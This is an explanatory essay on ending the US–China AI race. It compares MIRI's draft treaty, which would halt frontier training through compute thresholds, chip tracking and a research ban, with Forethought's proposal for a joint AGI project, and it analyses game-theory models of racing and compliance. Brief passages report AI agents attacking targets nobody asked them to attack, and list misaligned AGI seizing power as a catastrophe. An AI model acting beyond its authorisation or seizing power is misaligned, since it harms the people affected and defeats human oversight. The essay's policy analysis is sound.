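# An international treaty or a single shared AGI project: two responses to an AI arms race

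## The AI race and the two ways proposed to end it

An AI arms race is a competition between states, and between state-backed companies, to be first to build artificial intelligence powerful enough to shift the balance of economic and military strength. The main competitors at the end of 2026 are American and Chinese. People who want to end the race by agreement have proposed two plans. One is a treaty under which states would restrict or halt the most advanced work everywhere. The other is a single project in which several governments would build the technology together. To end the race, a joint project would need most of what the treaty needs, even though it aims to build the technology rather than restrict it.

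### Who is racing

Companies do most of the competing in the AI race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese firms that take turns near the top. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures what AI models can do, every such model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

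Other sources measure China's lag behind the US differently. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, because a small difference in performance may take many months to close.

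The two governments back their companies in different ways. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, contrasted his remark with the view of Chinese experts that no winner would escape the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms for American AI companies as pressing on, sounding optimistic and policing themselves. Chinese developers have mostly bet on openness. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, most of them publish their models' code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and charge far less than foreign competitors, so that wide use of the models leads to further improvement.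 *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings discussion from June 2026, was about whether "race" is the right word for two such different strategies. The word is right in at least one respect, because American leaders give China's progress as a reason for not stopping.

Some leaders of the AI race would nonetheless like to slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, gave two reasons for doing so: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on safety work. He calls this pacing, meaning deliberately slowing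 frontier development without stopping it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, should share a Nobel peace prize for a deal on AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the deal would be "like a one-page document".

A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and is hardly any safer, because another company could still build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They call the situation a collective action problem, since each company may prefer a slower race but would still rather race than stop while the others continue. They say Elon Musk is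 in the race partly because he believes it would go on without him. It is much less clear that the governments share the companies' preference for a slower race. At the start of October, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### What they are racing for, and with what

The nearer goal of the AI race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. The further goal is superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. AGI might produce superintelligence quickly because it could do AI research.

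Authors set different thresholds for AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note that contains a draft treaty, requires the system to do human-level work and to be cheaper than the relevant people at every level of expertise. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, require only human-level performance across all cognitive domains. These differences matter in an agreement because a clause that takes effect "when AGI arrives" can't be applied until someone determines whether it has. Forethought's draft would leave that decision, if necessary, to a committee of experts.

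The term "superintelligence" can now mislead readers of American official documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies now have to use. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the old statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Super Intelligence in that sense includes spam filters, which nobody proposes to restrict by treaty.

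Definitions by capability are also hard for lawmakers to use because no one can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to write into a rule because a developer can estimate it in advance. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and slightly more for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule bans a training run or requires monitoring.

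State control is conceivable only because compute also depends on physical hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and sixteen H100s, a widely used type, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few companies can make the chips or the tools for making them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Forethought also names the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the supply chain. A government that wanted to control frontier training could start with some factories and large data centres, whereas controlling the writing of software would require watching everybody with a computer.

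A shortage of chips seems to slow an AI developer without stopping it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and treats this as a huge handicap for the two firms. Yet Chinese developers as a group trail by months. Better methods also make any compute threshold less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, work that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. They conclude that limits on chips are not enough and that an agreement must also restrict some research.

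### Two arrangements, four questions

Under a treaty regime, states accept limits on AI development and a system for checking compliance, but they don't build AI together. A shared project is a single AI development effort that several governments fund and oversee. The two approaches differ in who may train frontier models, what the agreement forbids, who owns the result, and who makes decisions. Two drafts are specific enough to compare on all four points.

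| | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Draft project by Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Who may train frontier models? | Nobody, until the parties lift the halt | The project, through one or more companies that it hires |
| What does it forbid? | Training above 10^24 FLOP, research that leads towards superintelligence, and large groups of chips outside monitored sites | Training above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval |
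| Who owns the result? | There is no new frontier model to own | The project owns the models; investors share the profit |
| Who decides? | A council that begins with the United States and China | Member governments, with votes in proportion to their equity |

The project's limit on training compute is a thousand times the treaty's. The treaty's limit is a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, because the treaty aims to keep everyone well short of superintelligence and its designers prefer to err on the low side. The project's limit only needs to keep outsiders from overtaking the project. Members may train above that limit if they get approval and accept oversight to show that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research, so a large model for some other purpose could be lawful outside the project.

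The drafts differ more over ownership. A halt leaves nothing new to divide, which removes one source of dispute, but everybody forgoes the benefits of better AI and the United States gives up its lead. The founders of a shared project have to agree in advance on how to divide something whose value nobody can estimate. Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and require a two-thirds majority for major decisions. The United States could then win any ordinary vote alone and block any major one, since the other members' combined 48 per cent would fall well short of two thirds.

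Both arrangements depend on verification, which means checking that the parties are keeping the agreement. Both could also end in breakout, where a party leaves or breaks the agreement to reach the forbidden capability before others can respond. Under a treaty, the worry is that a country would run a secret programme or openly race to build the capability with chips already in the country. A shared project also raises a worry about its host states, the states where its data centres or staff are located. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the United States would seize the data centres once they had produced AGI.

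### Why a project that ends the race contains a ban

If ten governments jointly found and fund a laboratory and supervise it well, but no one else changes course, American companies will still compete with one another and with Chinese ones. The new laboratory must keep up with them or become irrelevant, and if it keeps up, it becomes another competitor under the same pressure to hurry. The race may well speed up too, because Forethought wants its project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in the hope that a project far enough ahead could slow down at the dangerous moments.

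An international project meant to end the race has to keep rivals out of the race. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that proposals to manage AI risk through an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. A shared project whose members ban frontier development outside it is called an exclusive project. The ban is effectively a treaty, because states promise not to develop frontier AI outside the project or let anyone in their territory do so, and they need to know that the others are keeping the promise. That means finding the chips and checking what they are being used for, much as under a halt.

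Forethought allows for a monopoly in fact as well as in law, so a project might get one simply by outspending everyone. But that would be a way of winning the race, and the monopoly would last only as long as rivals stayed behind. Chinese developers are seven months behind on average, so a project that paused for a year would probably lose its lead.

Who signs also matters a great deal. In Forethought's plan, the founders are the United States and eight allies. China may join later, but if it refuses and continues frontier training, the members exclude it from trade in AI. If China accepts that exclusion and keeps training, the project would end the race among the allies but not the main race, with China. Scher and colleagues instead make the United States and China the first two parties, because they think a halt is worth little without both.

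Scher and colleagues also list a cautious, globally monitored AI development project among the conditions under which states might one day lift their halt. A treaty could therefore come first and a shared project later, under the same system of checks.

The choice is therefore between banning frontier AI development entirely, banning it for all but one licensed builder, and setting common rules for several builders. This makes "treaty or project?" a slightly misleading question. Amodei (2026) argues for common rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes American legislation that would place outside evaluators inside the companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, while the United States also seeks coordination with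 China. Several companies would go on training frontier models, and each would own what it made. If states wrote such rules into an agreement and checked compliance, that too would be a treaty regime, though a far looser one than a halt. In one respect it would also be looser than an exclusive project, which requires every frontier developer but one to stop.

Any such agreement has to improve on what states might do without one. A state can try to win the race by pressing ahead while holding its opponents back. It can also combine its AI development in a single national project, which could probably make decisions faster than an international one but would put fewer constraints on the country that controlled it. Or it can leave development to regulated private companies, which concentrates less power in one place but keeps the companies competing with each other.

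## Why states race and what would make them stop

A government that has no agreement with its rivals must choose between racing and holding back without knowing what they will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, distinguishes two situations in which all governments may end up racing even though they would all be better off if none did. A believable promise to stop could end the race in only one of them.

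### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, each side does best by holding back, as long as the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give payoffs for both games. They defend the stag hunt model and attribute the prisoner's dilemma model to people who favour racing.

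| What the state does | What its rival does | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that trusted its rival completely would still race. In the stag hunt, a state that trusts its rival gets 5 by holding back and only 3 by racing, so it races only out of fear that its rival will race. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice once the state thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum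 warn that only the order of the payoffs means much. For example, if mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the state would have to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back.

What states believe about AI determines which game they are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome then depends on four quantities: how far one state is ahead, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad a loss of control would be. The paper measures the last of these, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

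If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas put the boundaries at about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced, because racing would only add to the danger. The boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning. A state is therefore in a stag hunt, and open to an agreement, if it thinks losing control would be clearly worse than losing the race.

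When one state is ahead, the two become willing to pause at different values of C. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, it will pause regardless of what its rival does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard will keep racing against a paused leader until C passes about 3.6. Between those values, the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

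Their "pause" is closer to developing AI with every possible precaution than to the halt in a treaty, since one of the pausing states can still win. They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. But much of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and summit declarations. These show that researchers and the public are worried, but they are weaker evidence of how a government would weigh the danger against falling behind.

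Other analysts disagree about which game fits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further, arguing that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first, should also expect a race to risk great-power war and loss of control. Those beliefs make racing look necessary, but with these risks included, the game would look like a stag hunt.

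### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) offered an early answer to the question of how much safety a racing developer gives up. In its model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e stands for enmity. Disaster is worth 0 to everybody, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

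When a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, cutting its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls with more teams or more enmity. Safety rises with μ, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

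The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, worked out from their formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that has taken risks with safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. In the table, halving enmity lowers the risk by more than cutting the number of teams from five to two, except when each team knows only its own capability. That favours a shared project if its members care less about who comes first. A promise by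 the winner to share its profits would also reduce enmity, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model.

The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know how far along they or their rivals are. A leading team that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's progress chooses a moderate level of safety. This seems to be a problem for any treaty, since inspectors would show each side how far the other has got.

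But the teams in this model choose once and at the same time, so none can respond to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the leading firm outruns safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

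The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters would arrive during a race. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between these limits, both racing and the slower pace are stable, much as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

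With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer to slow down together. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits. By racing from the start it earns 0.3448, which is less than 2 per cent more but enough to make slowing down alone a mistake.

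Information helps in this model. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and the response then comes too late to erase that lead. In the middle range of risk, firms can therefore sustain a slower pace only if progress becomes visible soon enough. The two models reach different conclusions about transparency because they differ in what the parties can do with the information. Seeing a rival close behind is dangerous when a party can only respond by speeding up, but parties to an agreement can instead make their restraint conditional on what they see. A treaty is much more like the second case.

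### When keeping an agreement pays

An agreement can fail even if every party expects the race to end badly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it, because letting the other side go first seems worse. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there because they don't change the payoffs. A workable agreement has to change what a party gets by complying or by cheating.

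Let R be the value to a state of complying, B the value of a successful breakout, P the value of being caught, and d the chance of being caught in time, which means before the state has the forbidden capability. A state that breaks out can expect (1 − d)B + dP. Complying pays if

R ≥ (1 − d)B + dP,

and, as long as B is greater than P, this rearranges to

d ≥ (B − R)/(B − P).

The right-hand side is the smallest chance of detection that makes cheating unattractive. The numbers below are invented and show only how the condition behaves.

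| Invented case | R | B | P | Smallest sufficient d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that halts development | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A share in a joint project's output | 7.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same share, with a 20% chance that the host seizes the project | 6.2 | 10 | 0 | 0.38 |
| The treaty, with a 10% chance that a breakout ends in catastrophe | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The share makes members easier to deter because they have more to lose. But a member that would be left with only 1 after a seizure has to discount its share for that risk. In this example, a 20 per cent risk of seizure lowers its expected payoff to 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2, which removes most of the project's advantage over the treaty. A risk of about 23 per cent would remove all of it. The condition also has to hold for the host, whose B may be higher than anyone else's because the data centres are already on its territory.

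In the last case, a catastrophe worth −30 lowers the value of a breakout to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so cheating is worth no more than complying even if nobody is watching. This result depends on how likely the government itself thinks a catastrophe is. A government that put the chance at 1 per cent would value a breakout at 9.6, and the treaty would again need a d of about 0.38. Persuading a government that the danger is real can therefore help compliance as much as a large improvement in inspection.

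Penalties can also lower the required d. If sanctions took P from 0 to −10, a d of 0.2 would be enough for the treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe developers who get caught receive nothing because nobody adopts their products, which corresponds to P = 0. But a state could still benefit from a powerful military system that nobody else adopted.

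The condition simplifies the real decision, in part by treating R as fixed. Complying is worth much less to a state that expects the other party to cheat, and doubt on one side can raise doubt on the other. The parties' confidence that they would detect a breach therefore affects R as well as d.

### The case for racing

According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the popular argument for racing is that if we don't build AGI, they will, and that would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a fuller version with four premises: AGI is feasible soon; a state that controlled it while competitors did not would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world; a state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other state is already racing or probably will. They define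 AGI as systems at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive domain.

They don't dispute the premise about feasibility, which looks stronger now than when they wrote. Amodei describes AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

They are more doubtful about the decisive advantage. It may require a long lead, since a state might dominate rivals fifteen steps behind but not rivals one step behind. Long leads are also hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model's weights, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level protects against the most determined state attackers. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. A desperate rival could also sabotage a data centre or fire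 missiles at it. Supporters of racing can answer that once AI automates AI research, a few months' lead might grow into a very long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result, in which case nobody would have the advantage. I think this exchange establishes at most that a decisive advantage is uncertain. A government might still race to avoid a small chance of a rival gaining one.

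They argue that winning would not make the winner safe, though they don't dispute that it matters who wins. They list five possible catastrophes: misaligned AGI seizes power, somebody misuses AGI that works as intended, a state that is about to lose starts a preventive war, a run of disruptions ends in social collapse, or people gradually hand over power to AI. Solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers intend, would by itself remove only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, negotiations and institutions, which take more time to develop than a race allows. Racing could also weaken nuclear deterrence, because AI might help a state locate its enemy's submarines and missiles, and even a mistaken belief that it could do so might put nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

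The premise that others are racing had the least support in 2025, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little government investment in frontier systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race was mainly among American companies. Yet in late 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of over $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues take this example from critics of a moratorium. A stronger objection to the premise is that racing makes it true, because a state that sees its rival racing has more reason to race.

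Supporters of racing add that it would bring the great benefits of AGI sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study and work with. Postponing those benefits is a real drawback of delay. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

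They move from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt by changing the payoffs in steps. The dangers of a race lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A state then gets 3 whether it races or not if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 by racing if its rival races, so racing is still never the worse choice. Holding back becomes better, if the rival also holds back, only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. So their case against racing depends on something like a working agreement, and it doesn't show that states would restrain themselves without one. They also take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic because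 a state can influence its rival's choice.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Anthropic has provided a small test of unilateral restraint. At the end of November 2026, it disclosed a six-week delay in pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small partly because the company's other research continues.

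Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland expects that doing so throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic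 is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

These are forecasts about mild measures. A company that stopped all its research would delay itself by much more, but its competitors would continue. One party's restraint may matter more for how it changes what others do. Amodei believes that rivals copy responsible practices once they see job candidates choosing Anthropic because of them. That may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a company that delays for long loses its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader gains from slowing down in the middle range of risk only if its rival then slows down too.

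Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, the United States should resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it should then proceed as slowly as it could without losing.

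## A treaty that halts development

The most detailed plan for halting AI development is the fifteen-article draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. They call its numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them. They also concede that the political will to sign it doesn't exist, and they wrote it for a time when American and Chinese leaders have come to fear superintelligence.

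### What the agreement bans

Under Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from building it, and to help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. Article II defines superintelligence more narrowly than most authors do, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could show that a half-trained model would have this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

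Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council acts only by consensus, so either country can block a decision. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency, its director can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Article IV sets the limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
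|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors approve the run in advance and may pause it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the middle band, the developer must show the technical body its code and data. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, so an American university that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need a Chinese inspector's signature. The technical body may make exceptions, even above 10^24, for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

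People could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above the limit. Between 50 and 100 such models existed by mid-2025, and many had published weights that nobody could withdraw.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a deliberate gamble. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the aim is to allow the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and that nobody knows how much compute that allows. Researchers can predict from compute how well a model will predict text, but only if methods and data stay the same, and they can't reliably infer from this how capable it will be at tasks such as AI research. MIRI therefore chose a low limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, a tiny fraction of what frontier developers spend.

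Compute thresholds had a short history in national law before this. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first one to take effect anywhere. President Trump later revoked the order.

### Where the chips go

Articles V to VII apply to hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s has to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares sixteen H100s to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay where they are, but the owners of small clusters may have to move them into larger facilities and use them remotely.

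Each government has 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register with the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before anyone moves a chip. An appendix contains a slower timetable:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | When authorities should have it under monitoring |
|---|---|
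| Over 10,000 | Day 1 |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 |
| Over 100 | Day 100 |
| Over 16 | Within two years |

The 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. That may matter little at first, because most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities, but it matters more as training gets cheaper.

Under Article VI, inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The council may also cap yearly production so that no country can stockpile chips for a breakout. Members can normally buy chips from one another, but under the draft, they refuse sales to non-members by default. This gives other states a reason to join, since membership is the way to keep using AI hardware.

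Article VII requires continuous checks on how chips in declared facilities are used, with methods ranging from resident inspectors to devices on the chips. The main task is to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. If inspectors can't do this at a site, its operators must switch off the chips.

### Why it restricts research

Limits on compute weaken as training methods improve. Suppose that training a model with a particular ability takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins, and that this requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, training the model takes 10^24/r^t FLOP. The requirement drops below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which no one needs permission, once r^t exceeds 100, which takes log 100/log r years.

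With the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues use, this happens after about 4.2 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which shortens the time to about 2.6 years.

The largest group of chips the treaty allows outside monitored sites is sixteen H100s. On favourable assumptions, they would take about 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. The next table shows how long they would take to train the same model if research continued.

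| Years after the agreement begins | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 days | 730 days |
| 1 | 243 days | 122 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |
| 4 | 9 days | 14 hours |

A treaty violator who needs only nine days can finish before anyone has a reason to investigate, whereas one who needs two years risks discovery and has to use ageing chips.

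One answer is to keep lowering the limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed this in an early draft treaty, which started with the same ban at 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21, and had the parties review the ban every year because they would need to lower it as methods improved. But after following the trend for four years, the limit would be low enough for a small laboratory to reach in about a week. If the trend continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

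They give two further reasons for restricting research. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is roughly two years' progress at the rate of threefold a year. Inspectors might get no warning of a jump like that. Second, somebody might find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need, and a compute limit would then hardly restrict them.

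Article VIII therefore covers research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. The technical body decides which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members may not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body also keeps a list of approved training methods for the middle band, and inspectors check each run against it. An unfamiliar method in a declared run would be a sign that someone had done banned research.

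The research ban has to work well, though not perfectly. By the same formula, if it slowed the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, a model would take about 11 years to slip from the upper limit to the lower one. For that to take 25 years, governments would have to hold the fall to about 1.2-fold a year. The treaty is meant to allow a halt that can last for decades, so it relies on the research ban at least as much as on the count of chips.

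### The limits and frontier models

By 2025, according to MIRI, developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten times the proposed limit. The first was GPT-4.

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times the limit. If research kept making training three times as efficient each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after 4.2 years, and without approval after 8.4. At the sixfold rate, these times would be 2.6 and 5.1 years. The agreement would have to take effect soon, or start from a lower limit, to keep the intended margin. MIRI expected a delay of one or two years before it took effect. Two years at the sixfold rate would let a 10^24 FLOP training run match one that had previously taken 3.6 × 10^25.

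### Enforcement and withdrawal

If one party suspects another of cheating, it can demand an explanation within five days and ask the council for an inspection at short notice. The council can order a violator to give up hardware and can call for sanctions. Under Article XII, which goes further than most treaties, a party with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage the work by cyberattack or destroy the facility by military force. It must explain its action publicly and stop once the threat has ended, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

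That promise would be hard for a nuclear power to keep after a strike on its own territory, so the clause probably has more force against smaller states. The council's voting rule also protects its two founders, China and the United States, because a short-notice inspection needs consensus and either country could veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose work the agreement explicitly supports, and on the deterrent effect of Article XII, which allows action before the council has reviewed it.

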